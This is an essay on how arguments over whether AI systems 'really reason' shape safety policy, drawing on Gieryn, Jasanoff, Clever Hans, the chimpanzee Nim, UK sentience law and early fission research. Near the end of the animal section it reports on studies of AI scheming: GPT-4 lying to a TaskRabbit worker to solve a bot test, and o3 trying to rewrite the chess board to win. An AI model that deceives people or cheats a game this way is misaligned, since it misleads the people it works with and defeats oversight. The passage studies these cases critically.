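# How disputes over whether AI systems really reason shape safety policy

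## What the dispute is about and how such disputes are studied

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. A reasoning model is a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers, companies and politicians disagree about whether such systems reason or only imitate reasoning, and officials draw on this disagreement when they judge risks. A minister has grounds to fund AI systems, or to regulate them quickly, if they will soon reason as people do, and grounds to wait if they only imitate reasoning. In 2025 researchers at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the apparent reasoning of new models collapses on hard puzzles. The same year, a group of scientists wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European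 Commission, asking her to retract a claim that AI would soon approach human reasoning.

The dispute stems partly from the word "reasoning" itself and partly from what people stand to gain from using it one way or another. Sociologists of science have studied such interests for decades, mostly in cases that didn't involve AI.

### Three meanings of "really reasons"

A system reasons in what can be called the performance sense if it solves problems that a person would need reasoning to solve, such as proving a theorem or finding the fault in a long program. The transfer sense also requires it to handle new kinds of problem reliably, even when someone changes the names, numbers or setting. In the process sense, whether a system reasons depends on how it reaches its answers. A pupil who has memorised the answer key gets full marks without reasoning, and people who use "reasoning" in this sense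 suspect that language models do something similar on a vast scale.

One can accept one of these and deny another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, says that the models show some capacity for inference but are more limited than humans in robustness, abstraction and transfer. It also reports the view of van Rooij and Guest, who call current AI systems "decoys" because researchers who treat them as models of the human mind may mistake success at particular tasks for evidence of human-like cognition. Their objection is about process, so it would still apply if the systems passed every test.

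Technical usage adds to the confusion. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, trace how "reasoning" came back into the field with chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write intermediate text before its final answer. The researchers who introduced the method left open whether the network was actually reasoning, but they wrote in their title that the prompting "elicits reasoning". LaCroix and colleagues call this pattern glosslighting, which means using a technically redefined word to evoke its familiar meaning while keeping the option of retreating to the technical one. They add that this can happen without anyone intending it. According to *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), when psychological words like this enter AI governance, each community believes that the other reads them as it does, so neither asks what the other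 means.

Legislators can misread the term "reasoning model" in two ways. Some may assume that the system has a mind. Others may learn that "reasoning" only means generating extra text and conclude that the system cannot do the tasks it is given, which does not follow.

Some harms depend only on a system's capability, meaning what it can do under stated conditions, whatever process produces the result. If a program finds a flaw in a hospital's network and writes code that exploits it, the hospital loses its records whether the program reasoned its way to the flaw or assembled the attack from fragments of old ones. An attacker using such a program may not need it to be reliable either. If it succeeds on only 5% of independent attempts, and the attacker can tell which attempt worked, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success.

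A hospital that wants the same system to calculate drug doses, by contrast, cannot throw away the bad attempts, and it will meet patients unlike any in the tests. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points to the "massive increase in rigour and evidence" between everyday reliability and the reliability of aviation. Nobody can test every case, so at that level people need some understanding of why the system works to predict where it will fail. The system's process therefore matters for making it reliable. Process also matters if a company plans to supervise a model by reading its written steps, which only works if those steps are related to what the model then does.

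Ordinary test scores give limited evidence of how an AI system reaches its answers. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) examined a set of questions meant to test whether AI agents can make discoveries from biological data. A reference statistic could settle only 22 of the 193 questions from the data supplied, and for four of those 22 the data did not support the official answer. An agent could score well on such a test by recalling the literature. This is a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

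### Boundary-work

Philosophers have long asked how to tell science from everything else. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied how scientists draw this distinction in public. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) defines boundary-work as attributing selected characteristics to science for the purpose of "constructing a social boundary that distinguishes some intellectual activities as 'non-science'". He argued that scientists do this to gain or keep authority and resources.

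His main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and campaigned for public support of science. Tyndall had to compete with both religion and engineering, and he described science differently against each. The Church had authority over explanations of nature and over the school curriculum, and the clergy took credit when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid after a day of public prayer. Against religion, Tyndall presented science as useful, empirical and free of emotion. He encouraged an experiment, never carried out, that would have directed the nation's prayers at one hospital and compared its death rates before and after. Engineers had built steam engines and telegraphs without much help from professors, and many Britons concluded that industry did not need science. Against the engineers, Tyndall presented science as theoretical,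 a search for unseen causes pursued for its own sake. He told one audience that science, like the *Iliad*, did not have to justify itself by practical applications.

Tyndall described science as practical to distinguish it from religion, and as more than practical to distinguish it from the work of mechanics. Gieryn does not accuse him of dishonesty, since science is both empirical and theoretical, and Tyndall emphasized whichever aspect better set it apart from the rival in question.

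Gieryn identifies three occasions for this style of argument. The first is when a profession expands into territory that another claims, as with Tyndall. The second is when it expels rivals. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists dismissed phrenology, the reading of character from bumps on the skull, as pseudo-science, and its champion George Combe failed to get a university chair. The third is when a profession defends its autonomy. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, responding to fears that American research was helping the Soviet military, argued that university science was "basic" and so hardly a source of the leaks. The panel also told legislators that this basic science was essential to American technology.

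Gieryn expected this style of argument to appear well beyond disputes over the boundary of science, and it does appear in disputes over what AI can do. But unlike Combe, who could answer the anatomists and had a career to lose, a language model can't argue its own case and has no career. The people around it are the ones who stand to gain or lose investment, research grants, and the standing to advise governments. Developers can also benefit from drawing the boundary in two different ways, as Tyndall did. LaCroix and colleagues describe companies that enjoy the persuasive force of words like "think" but fall back on a purely operational description when challenged.

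Skeptics have professional interests as well. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, conclude that the intelligence is "in the humans not the LLMs". They also hold that the study of AI must start from an understanding of human knowledge, which experts in human knowledge can best provide. Collins is himself a sociologist of knowledge. This is what Gieryn calls expansion, a claim to authority over a question that computer scientists regard as theirs, and Collins and Thorne support it with a serious argument.

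Another difference is that a line drawn around ability can be publicly proved wrong. "No machine of this type can do that" is a forecast, and a machine may do it the following year, whereas "Science is not religion" forecasts nothing in particular. Collins and Thorne concede that AI keeps producing startling breakthroughs, "most of which have been declared to be impossible by critics". A critic whose line has failed can abandon it or redraw it further back, typically by shifting the claim from what the machine does to how it does it. The new claim may be correct, but it is a different claim and may be irrelevant to a policy that rested on the old one.

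### When the boundary runs through a regulation

Sheila Jasanoff applied the idea to government in *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* (1987), a study of American rules on cancer-causing chemicals. She found that scientists, officials and interest groups all used boundary-defining language to separate science from policy. They did so to settle who had the right to interpret the evidence, since scientists decide the questions that count as science.

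*Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) describes a dispute over ozone in which the technique was used. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed its ozone standard in the late 1970s, its official scientific panel criticized the agency's data and arguments. The EPA then consulted a friendlier committee and declared that some matters, including what counts as an "adverse health effect", were policy and needed no scientific review. This led to a lawsuit and much criticism. In the next review, the agency let its scientists also discuss questions on the border between science and policy, and they supported a disputed method of assessing risk, though the agency had also improved the method by then.

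Her account of Alar, a growth regulator for plants, is about timing. The EPA's pesticide office concluded from animal studies that Alar posed a significant cancer risk and should come off the market promptly. An outside scientific panel judged all of those studies too flawed to use for a quantitative estimate, so the agency felt it could only ask the manufacturer for more tests. The new tests apparently confirmed the earlier findings, and the manufacturer withdrew the product after a public outcry.

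Jasanoff concludes from such cases that when data are uncertain, skeptics can almost always say that more research would clarify the choice, so the regulator has to trade more data against quicker action. Some experts would rather risk a missed warning, which is a failure to act on a danger that proves real. Others would rather risk a false alarm, which is action against a danger that proves absent or much smaller than feared. A government's evidence threshold is the amount of proof it demands before it acts, and no experiment can set it. Whether a model reasons sounds like a question for scientists, but legislators have to decide how sure they must be before they require a safety test. A legislator who makes that decision by quoting a scientist on reasoning has chosen a threshold without saying so.

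### Tests that cannot settle the matter

Even a good test may not settle the scientific half of the problem, for reasons Collins's earlier work explains. *The experimenters' regress* (Godin and Gingras, 2002) summarises his argument that only good instruments produce facts, but scientists can recognise an instrument as good only if it produces facts. Collins's best-known case is the search for gravitational waves around 1970. One physicist reported detecting them, while others found nothing with their own detectors. The detectors that found nothing were sound only if there were no waves of that strength to find. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) describes Collins's view that the circle is broken by an agreement that comes essentially from outside the experiment.

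Both sides can explain away the results of machine reasoning tests. Doubters say that a model passed because the answers were in its training text, and enthusiasts blame a failure on a defect in the test. Collins and Thorne discuss an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a famous probability puzzle, which ChatGPT got wrong in 2023 and later models got right. They attribute the change to new human writing about the puzzle or to corrections by hand, rather than to better reasoning. They then invent a new variant, report that models and people answer it very differently, and predict that the models will soon catch up by the same means. They may be right, but models whose reasoning had improved would also fail at first and succeed later, so the sequence cannot decide between the two explanations. A problem that nobody had solved or discussed in writing would be a better test.

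The philosopher Allan Franklin thinks Collins exaggerates the importance of the circle. Physicists calibrate an instrument by feeding it an artificial signal of known size and checking that it registers. In *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin argues that the gravitational-wave case is not typical of physics, and he cites another of Collins's own examples against him. Scientists had great difficulty copying a new type of laser, but by Collins's account there was "never any doubt about when one was working and when it was not".

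Claims about AI performance often resemble the laser case, since attack code either opens the hospital's network or does not. Claims about process are closer to the gravitational-wave case, and calibration helps with them up to a point. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* includes four genetics problems in which a given edit to the data changes the right answer by an exactly known amount. The edit is an artificial signal in Franklin's sense, and an agent whose answer doesn't change was not following the evidence. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) checks the scoring of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare AI systems. It compares official verdicts with expert readings of what the agent did, and reruns the tests that use a language model as judge to see whether the scores repeat. Checks like these can expose a bad test, but they can't settle who is right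 when two people mean different things by "reasoning". *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) warns that a premature verdict either way can lead to flawed policy.

### Whom to believe

A government without decisive tests will ask experts, and the people who built the technology presumably know it best. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) draws heavily on his research on nuclear missile guidance to describe how doubt varies with distance from a technology. People who produce the knowledge have some doubts, because they saw how it came about. Committed users one step away have the fewest, and outsiders who distrust the technology or favour a rival have the most. MacKenzie therefore calls the expectation that closeness brings confidence an oversimplification. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe described the doubts of those closest to the work in The Christian Science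 Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*: "The more you know about models, the less you trust them".

The trough describes how certain people are, not how accurate they are. Myanna Lahsen, who interviewed and observed climate modellers, found it hard to separate producers from users. She also found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to spot the shortcomings of their own models. Both findings are reasons to be wary of taking an AI developer's word that a system does or does not reason. Developers use their own systems every day, so they belong at two points on the curve, as both producers and users.

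They also have something to sell. An essay published by 4S, a scholarly society for social studies of science, defines hype as promotion, exaggerated claims, collective frenzy and strong emotion that influence economic trends and political agendas. The essay notes that researchers in the "sociology of expectations" have studied for more than twenty years how excitement about an innovation attracts money and allies and clouds judgement. Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy* says that many investors urge founders to present the most ambitious vision they can, and that founders who comply are not so much lying as indifferent to whether it is true.

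People also use "hype" to dismiss other people's claims, and Powers (2012) observed that they apply the word almost by reflex. *Towards a Socioeconomics of Hype* (2026), which draws on interviews with 37 people in New York's AI industry, found that they distinguished their own work, which they saw as sober, from that of the "hype-beasts" in San Francisco, while profiting from the same visions of a transformed future. This is another example of boundary-work. A more useful definition of hype is any claim about present or future ability that goes beyond the evidence, whether it promises benefits or warns of dangers.

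Warnings are included partly because of Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech who coined the term "criti-hype". House of Ethics, a commentary site, says he uses it to mean criticism that both feeds hype and feeds on it. Such critics accept the seller's claims about what a product can do, but predict disaster where the seller promises great benefits. The seller may not object, because a warning that a product could destroy the world also implies that the product is powerful.

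Vinsel's idea has merit but is easy to misuse, because a warning can suit a company's marketing and still be accurate. LaCroix and colleagues mention the view that AI could threaten humanity's existence as a sign that some researchers may really believe the anthropomorphism, the projection of human traits onto machines. Some may, but a person can also conclude that AI could be such a threat by looking only at its performance, without supposing that the machine thinks.

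### Credit and truth

All these approaches face the objection that they treat true and false claims alike. The sociologist explains both Tyndall's and Combe's arguments by their interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* opens with the opposing view, that natural science is a reasonable enterprise based on valid experimental evidence, criticism and rational discussion.

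The objection is right that boundary-work explains how a claim gains credit, not whether it is true. Having a stake in the answer doesn't make someone right or wrong. The Edinburgh anatomists protected their own positions when they drove out the phrenologists, but they were also right that phrenology did not work. When the philosopher William Hamilton tested one of Combe's claims about the size of the cerebellum, he found the reverse, and Combe replied that phrenology was only an "estimative" science. A study that looked only at the anatomists' motives would miss this. A case study therefore has to find out who drew the line and what they gained by it, then check the evidence they had and what happened afterwards. This applies both to a company that announces a thinking machine and to a professor who says there is no such thing.

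### What a wrong guess costs

An invented example shows how much the dispute can matter to policy, and when it doesn't matter. A government suspects that a new AI system can do something dangerous. A safety rule would cost 10 units a year. If the system has the dangerous ability, the rule prevents harm worth 50 units a year; if not, it prevents nothing. If *p* is the probability that the system has the ability, the rule prevents an average of 50*p* units of harm a year, which is more than it costs when *p* is above 0.2.

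Suppose two years of research will settle the question whatever the government does in the meantime. If the government waits and the ability exists, it suffers harm of 100 but saves 20 on the rule, a net loss of 80. If it acts and the ability does not exist, it wastes 20. A skeptic who puts *p*, the probability that the ability exists, at 0.05 expects to lose 0.05 × 80 = 4 by waiting and 0.95 × 20 = 19 by acting, so she waits. With the same arithmetic, an enthusiast who puts *p* at 0.6 expects to lose 48 by waiting and 8 by acting, so he acts.

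A different price for the rule changes the result:

| Yearly cost of the rule | Acting pays if *p* exceeds | Two years' delay loses, if the ability exists | Two years of a needless rule lose | Skeptic (0.05) | Enthusiast (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 96 | 4 | acts | acts |
| 10 | 0.2 | 80 | 20 | waits | acts |
| 35 | 0.7 | 30 | 70 | waits | waits |

These two people's disagreement about ability affects the decision only if the rule costs between 2.5 and 30 a year. Both would act if it cost less and wait if it cost more, so the government would not need to settle the dispute. In real cases, some harms are irreversible or grow while the government waits, which lowers the threshold for acting, and some rules are hard to repeal, which raises it.

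A government also has to ask experts for the right probability. In the hospital example, *p* is the probability that the system can write working attack code. An expert might consistently put that at 0.6 and the probability that the system "really reasons", in the process sense, at 0.05. If the government asks her only whether the system reasons, it will use 0.05 as *p* and wait to act.

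## Animal minds: Clever Hans, the chimpanzee Nim and a law on crabs and octopuses

People argued about whether animals can think long before they argued about machines. In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, was showing visitors a horse called Hans that answered questions by tapping a forefoot. Hans added fractions, told the time, spelled words and picked the wrong note out of a chord. Von Osten charged nothing, and Hans sometimes answered strangers while his master was away, so fraud seemed unlikely. Some zoologists took Hans as evidence for Darwin's view that animal and human minds are essentially similar, while many newspaper readers suspected a swindle. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) explains why both were wrong.

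### Why the first commission found no trick

Thirteen men examined the horse on 11 and 12 September 1904, among them a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. They asked only whether anyone was signalling to Hans on purpose. Each watched a different part of von Osten's body, and nobody saw a signal.

They also tried five problems whose answers the questioner could not know. Schillings, a zoologist and former skeptic who had become a believer, gave Hans a number and went away. Von Osten then came in and asked Hans to calculate with it. Hans mostly tapped the number he had been given. This could have counted as a failure, but a possible excuse in the record of the meeting is that Schillings had twice told Hans to "repeat" the number for von Osten.

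The commission ruled out tricks and also "unintentional signs of the kind which are at present familiar". Many readers took this to mean that Hans could think, which the commission had not said. Stumpf later admitted that he had expected any signals to be faint nasal whispers rather than movements, because he couldn't believe that a horse would see what a circus manager had missed.

### What Pfungst varied

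Oskar Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, carried out the decisive tests in October and November 1904, mostly in a tent in von Osten's courtyard. He varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. He mixed the conditions so that nobody could blame Hans's failures on his being tired or uncooperative.

When Hans had to tap out numbers printed on cards, he was right 98% of the time if the questioner had seen the card and 8% of the time if nobody had. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated the sums knowing the answers, he got 29 right.

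With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 2 of the 35 trials in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. An earlier series with smaller blinders shows how easily a poor control can mislead. Hans always strained to look at the questioner, and in 39 of those 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He answered 72% of these correctly. If Pfungst had counted them as trials in which Hans couldn't see the questioner, his score for such trials would have been about 53%, and he would have seemed not to need visual cues.

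Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst could then make Hans tap any number by making these movements deliberately, without asking a question. Summaries still get the cue wrong. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, which compares animal research with research on AI, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) write that the trainer cued Hans by breathing out. Pfungst had tested this and found that neither holding his breath nor breathing on the horse made any difference.

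Von Osten explained the failed trials by saying that Hans could tell when a questioner was ignorant and lost respect for him. He also believed that the horse could hear questions spoken only in the mind, and he ran his own experiment to prove it. In 20 trials he blocked the sound in ways he thought would defeat Hans, and Hans got 95% wrong. In 28 others he left a path for the sound, and Hans made no mistakes. Pfungst repeated the trials and got correct answers even with the sound supposedly blocked. He attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. This is an unusually visible case of the experimenters' regress, since Hans was responding to head movements that revealed each man's expectations, and so gave each man the results he expected.

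The people who suspected fraud did no better. They guessed that the secret signal came from von Osten's slouch hat, his long coat or his pocket full of carrots, mostly without testing these guesses. Pfungst settled the question by showing that he could produce and remove the effect at will.

Writers often use the case to illustrate Morgan's canon, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's rule that one should not explain behaviour by a complex mental process if a simpler one will do. Hans's behaviour had many possible simpler explanations, including rote memory, smell and heat from the questioner's body, and most of them were false. Researchers can use the canon to decide which explanations to rule out first, but they still need experiments to do so.

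Stumpf then concluded more than the tests justified. He wrote that they supported the old view that animals, at least up to the hoofed ones, cannot form concepts. The tests showed that Hans wasn't calculating, but they are weaker evidence about what a horse could learn, because Hans had spent four years being rewarded with bread and carrots and had found that he could get them by watching people.

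### Nim

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. By 1978 Francine Patterson, who was teaching a gorilla called Koko, had declared that "language is no longer the exclusive domain of man". Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to confirm this with a chimpanzee called Nim, who grew up among signers from the age of two weeks.

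*Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979) describes 19,203 combinations of two or more signs that Nim's teachers recorded between his 18th and 35th months. At first these looked like the beginnings of grammar. Nim put a verb before "me" or "Nim" 788 times and after it only 158 times, and a statistical check suggested that a habit of putting certain signs first or second could not explain his two-sign combinations overall. But over the last 19 months of the project, his vocabulary rose from 42 signs to 125 while the average length of his utterances stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs. The longer strings mostly repeated the same signs, and the longest was a 16-sign request for an orange.

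Terrace's team then transcribed three and a half hours of videotape. When Nim signed after a teacher, 39% of his utterances copied all or part of what the teacher had just signed and added nothing. The figure for children at a comparable stage was 18%, and it falls to 2% as they develop. Nim built on the teacher's utterance 7% of the time, compared with 21% for the children. He also interrupted constantly. Neither his teachers nor visiting experts fluent in sign language had noticed how much he depended on the teachers. In Scientific American's *Project Nim*, Terrace recalled that he had always watched Nim's hands, "because I thought they were making history", and so had missed the prompts.

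He then checked films of the other apes. In one by the Gardners, Washoe produced 35 sequences of two or more signs, each after a similar sign or a prompt from her teacher. She signed her famous phrase "baby in my drink", about a doll in a cup, after the teacher had pointed to the doll and then to the cup. Terrace and colleagues acknowledged that the films were short and edited, but they reasonably assumed that the film-makers had picked the best moments.

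The Gardners and their colleague Roger Fouts replied that Nim had been taught poorly. Their objection has some merit, since 60 temporary volunteers as well as the regular staff taught him over 46 months, and not all of his teachers signed fluently. But poor teaching does not explain why the same pattern appeared in the films of Washoe.

Each side also judged the apes by a standard that suited the result it expected. When Washoe was asked the colour of a red ball, the Gardners accepted "blue" as correct because blue is a colour. Terrace and colleagues would not call a string of signs a sentence until every simpler explanation had been ruled out, and they conceded that a small child's first strings of words would fail this test too. They replied that children go on to produce longer and more complex sentences, which Nim did not do. That seems a fair reason to treat the two differently, but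 it rests on what happened later, not on the early utterances.

Terrace and his colleagues reached a narrower conclusion than the one people remember. They wrote that there was no reason to regard an ape's string of signs as a sentence until someone had ruled out other explanations, and they said this only for "the moment". Columbia Magazine later reported the finding as "apes, he concluded, can't learn language". According to Summerfield and colleagues, a wholesale withdrawal of funding followed Terrace's paper; no comparable decision had depended on the Clever Hans case.

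### A law on crabs and octopuses

Unlike linguists, who can leave a question open for decades, a government deciding whether cooks may boil lobsters alive has to choose a rule before the question is settled. In 2021 a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch at the London School of Economics reviewed over 300 studies to assess whether two groups of animals are sentient, meaning that they can have feelings such as pain. Defra, the British environment department, had chosen the groups, which were cephalopods (such as octopuses and squid) and decapod crustaceans (such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps).

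Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) concede at the start of *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* that no set of signs could prove beyond reasonable doubt that an animal is sentient, because it might show them all and feel nothing. They argue that such proof is "too much to demand in this context". Britain had already taken this view in 1993, when it extended the rules on animal experiments to the common octopus even though its advisers said the evidence did not allow certainty.

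The team set eight criteria and stated, for each group of animals, how confident it was that the group met each one:

| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs |
|---|---|---|
| Has receptors for harmful stimuli | Very high | High |
| Has brain regions that combine information from several senses | Very high | Very high |
| Has nerve pathways linking the two | High | Low |
| Responds differently to harm under painkillers, anaesthetics or the body's own chemicals | High | Very high |
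| Weighs a threat against a reward | Medium | Low |
| Guards or tends the injured part of its body | Very high | Very high |
| Learns to link harm with other events, or new ways to avoid it | Very high | High |
| Seeks out painkillers or anaesthetics when injured | High | Very low |

"Very high" means the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt about that criterion, and "high" means the reviewers were convinced but some doubt remained. "Low" means the evidence is thin, not that the animal probably fails the criterion. High or very high confidence on seven or more criteria counts as very strong evidence of sentience, on five or six as strong, and on three or four as substantial. The evidence therefore counts as very strong for octopuses and strong for true crabs.

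A simple count gives the criteria equal weight, even though a creature without feelings could easily meet the first and the last is persuasive on its own, so Birch and colleagues call their scale a rule of thumb. Penaeid shrimps, a commercially farmed group, reached high confidence on just one criterion, a result the scale labels "sentience unknown or unlikely". The team still recommended that the law cover all of the roughly 15,000 decapod species. It pointed out that the law protects every vertebrate, although much of the evidence for mammals comes from laboratory rats. This argument is sensible, but it rests on fairness and caution rather than on evidence about shrimps.

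In a foreword, the Cambridge psychologist Nicola Clayton notes a tension between two fields that the review had to combine. Researchers in animal cognition try to rule out simpler explanations, as Morgan's canon requires, while researchers in animal welfare ask what an animal might be able to suffer. The canon guards against false positives, but if legislators relied on it alone, an animal would go unprotected until scientists had excluded every other explanation of its behaviour.

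*Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* changed the law. The government's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill covered only vertebrates until November 2021, when Lord Benyon tabled an amendment that added cephalopods and decapods. Both are in the definition of "animal" in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. A notice of the report, published under the same title, quotes the animal welfare minister, Lord Goldsmith, as saying, "The science is now clear that crustaceans and molluscs can feel pain". His statement left out the review's grades of confidence and claimed more certainty than the reviewers had. They also had not assessed snails or mussels, which are molluscs too.

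The Act places few demands on anyone outside government. It set up a committee to report on how well policy takes account of animals' welfare, and ministers have to respond to Parliament. The announcement *Crabs and lobsters now recognised as sentient beings* promised that the change would not affect existing laws, fishing or restaurants. Birch and colleagues had also asked for protection under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which forbids cruelty, and for a ban on boiling these animals alive without stunning wherever a more humane method exists. But the 2006 Act covered only vertebrates, as The Conversation's *Lobsters and octopuses have feelings says new animal welfare bill* points out, and *The legal protection of sentient invertebrates* (2023) still treated extending it as an open question. Graded evidence was enough for a rule that imposed few burdens, but it had not yet led to the more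 burdensome one, which requires stronger evidence.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, use the ape studies to criticise research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals that its makers did not intend. They find that this research also relies on anecdotes and has too few control conditions. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him so that he would solve a test meant to keep out bots, but the researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In another study, models answered certain questions wrongly after researchers told them to, which may show only that they follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues do not dismiss the danger, and they accept some of the results. In one chess study, OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the board in 74%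 of its games, and they think it is fair to call this cheating.

Their distinction between capability and propensity, which is what a system tends to do unasked, limits how far the ape studies apply to AI. If Nim signed only when prompted, the claim that he was making conversation fails. But an AI system that helps with crimes only when prompted is still a risk, because criminals will prompt it.

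Hans got his answers from people's cues during the test, so Pfungst could expose him by using questioners who did not know the answers. A language model trained on leaked test questions would pass that check because it would already have learned the answers.

Birch and colleagues define sentience as having feelings, with no need to reflect on them, so their criteria cannot be used to tell whether a machine reasons. Their method of grading evidence could be used elsewhere, but it benefited from old evidence staying relevant. They could cite a 1963 experiment on octopus arms because octopuses have not changed since. By contrast, Summerfield and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task AI systems can complete on their own doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would grow more than sixfold in 19 months, the period in which Nim's utterances did not get longer.

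## Nuclear fission and the X-ray laser: expert doubt and expert promotion in weapons policy

Pfungst could spend two months testing a horse because no decision depended on his answer. Physicists had less time in 1939, when war was close and a few of them suspected that someone could make a bomb from uranium. Several of the best had wrongly doubted that anyone would get useful energy out of the atom. Forty-five years later, one of America's most famous weapons scientists told officials about a laser that might shoot down the whole Soviet land-based missile force, but nobody has ever built it. In both cases, the experts had less influence on governments than the usual stories suggest.

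### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in England that hopes of getting power from split atoms were moonshine. New Zealand newspapers reported the remark within two days, in stories such as the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933).

Rutherford was discussing one method, firing protons at atoms with a machine that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had recently built. The machine used far more energy than it released. *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, compares getting power this way to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, Rutherford limited his claim to the equipment and knowledge physicists then had, and Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein agreed with him. He was right with that qualification, but people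 who retell the story usually leave it out, which makes his claim a wrong forecast about all future machines.

That same month Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of a way around the problem. If a nucleus hit by one neutron released two, those two could split two more nuclei and release four. A physicist who discussed the idea with Szilard in 1939 explains in a Web of Stories recording that ten doublings make a thousand neutrons and twenty make a million. About 80 doublings would reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

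In 1933 nobody knew of an element that behaved like this. Szilard patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found a suitable reaction in Germany at the end of 1938, when they discovered that uranium nuclei split. Rutherford's remark therefore delayed governments little, if at all, because they had nothing to build a project on until then.

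### Fermi's ten per cent

In January 1939 physicists knew that uranium split but not whether splitting released spare neutrons. Szilard took his worry about a chain reaction to the physicist Isidor Rabi, who asked Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, which If Anyone Builds It published to support a book about the danger of advanced AI, recounts that Fermi first answered "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, by which he meant 10%. Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if people may die of it.

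Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. Even with a better estimate of the odds, they would have had to choose between risking a false alarm and risking a missed warning.

Ten per cent may have been a sensible estimate. Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons uranium emitted when it split, which nobody had yet measured, and Fermi set about measuring it. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) describes how the two men worked together at Columbia University in 1939 and 1940, first to find out whether a chain reaction was feasible and then on the first reactor. Experiments soon showed that uranium usually emitted two neutrons when it split. Fermi's doubt caused little delay because he was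 willing to test it and the test was cheap.

American officials did not rely on his doubt either. President Roosevelt's Uranium Committee first met on 21 October 1939. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* records that the committee's report of 1 November named an atomic bomb as a possibility and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for experiments. But the government spent little. Columbia received a $40,000 contract in 1940, and Szilard explains in *Answers to Questions* (1963) that his own salary was only $4,000 a year partly because the work might come to nothing.

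### The calculation that changed policy

Physicists still had a good reason to think a bomb impossible. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. Only the other 0.7%, uranium-235, splits easily. A chain reaction in the natural mixture needs slow neutrons, and a slow reaction would blow the uranium apart before it released much energy.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, noticed a gap in this argument. Peierls had published a formula for the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, but had not put numbers into it. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch asked him around February 1940 what would happen in a large sample of pure uranium-235. Fast neutrons would be enough to sustain the reaction in such a sample. In *Frisch-Peierls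 Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) put the critical mass at about 600 grams and expected a bomb to explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite and destroy the centre of a large city.

*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) concludes that Frisch and Peierls's analysis was sound but their estimate of the critical mass was far too low. The critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is roughly 50 kilograms. They underestimated the radius by a factor of about four and, because mass grows with the cube of the radius, the mass by a factor of about eighty. The error made a bomb look much easier to build than it was. But they had found the right mechanism, which mattered more than the exact mass to a government deciding whether to investigate.

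Britain set up the MAUD Committee in spring 1940 to check the idea. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported to ministers that its members had begun with "more scepticism than belief" and had become convinced as they worked. By then the estimated critical mass had risen to about ten kilograms, which an aircraft could still carry.

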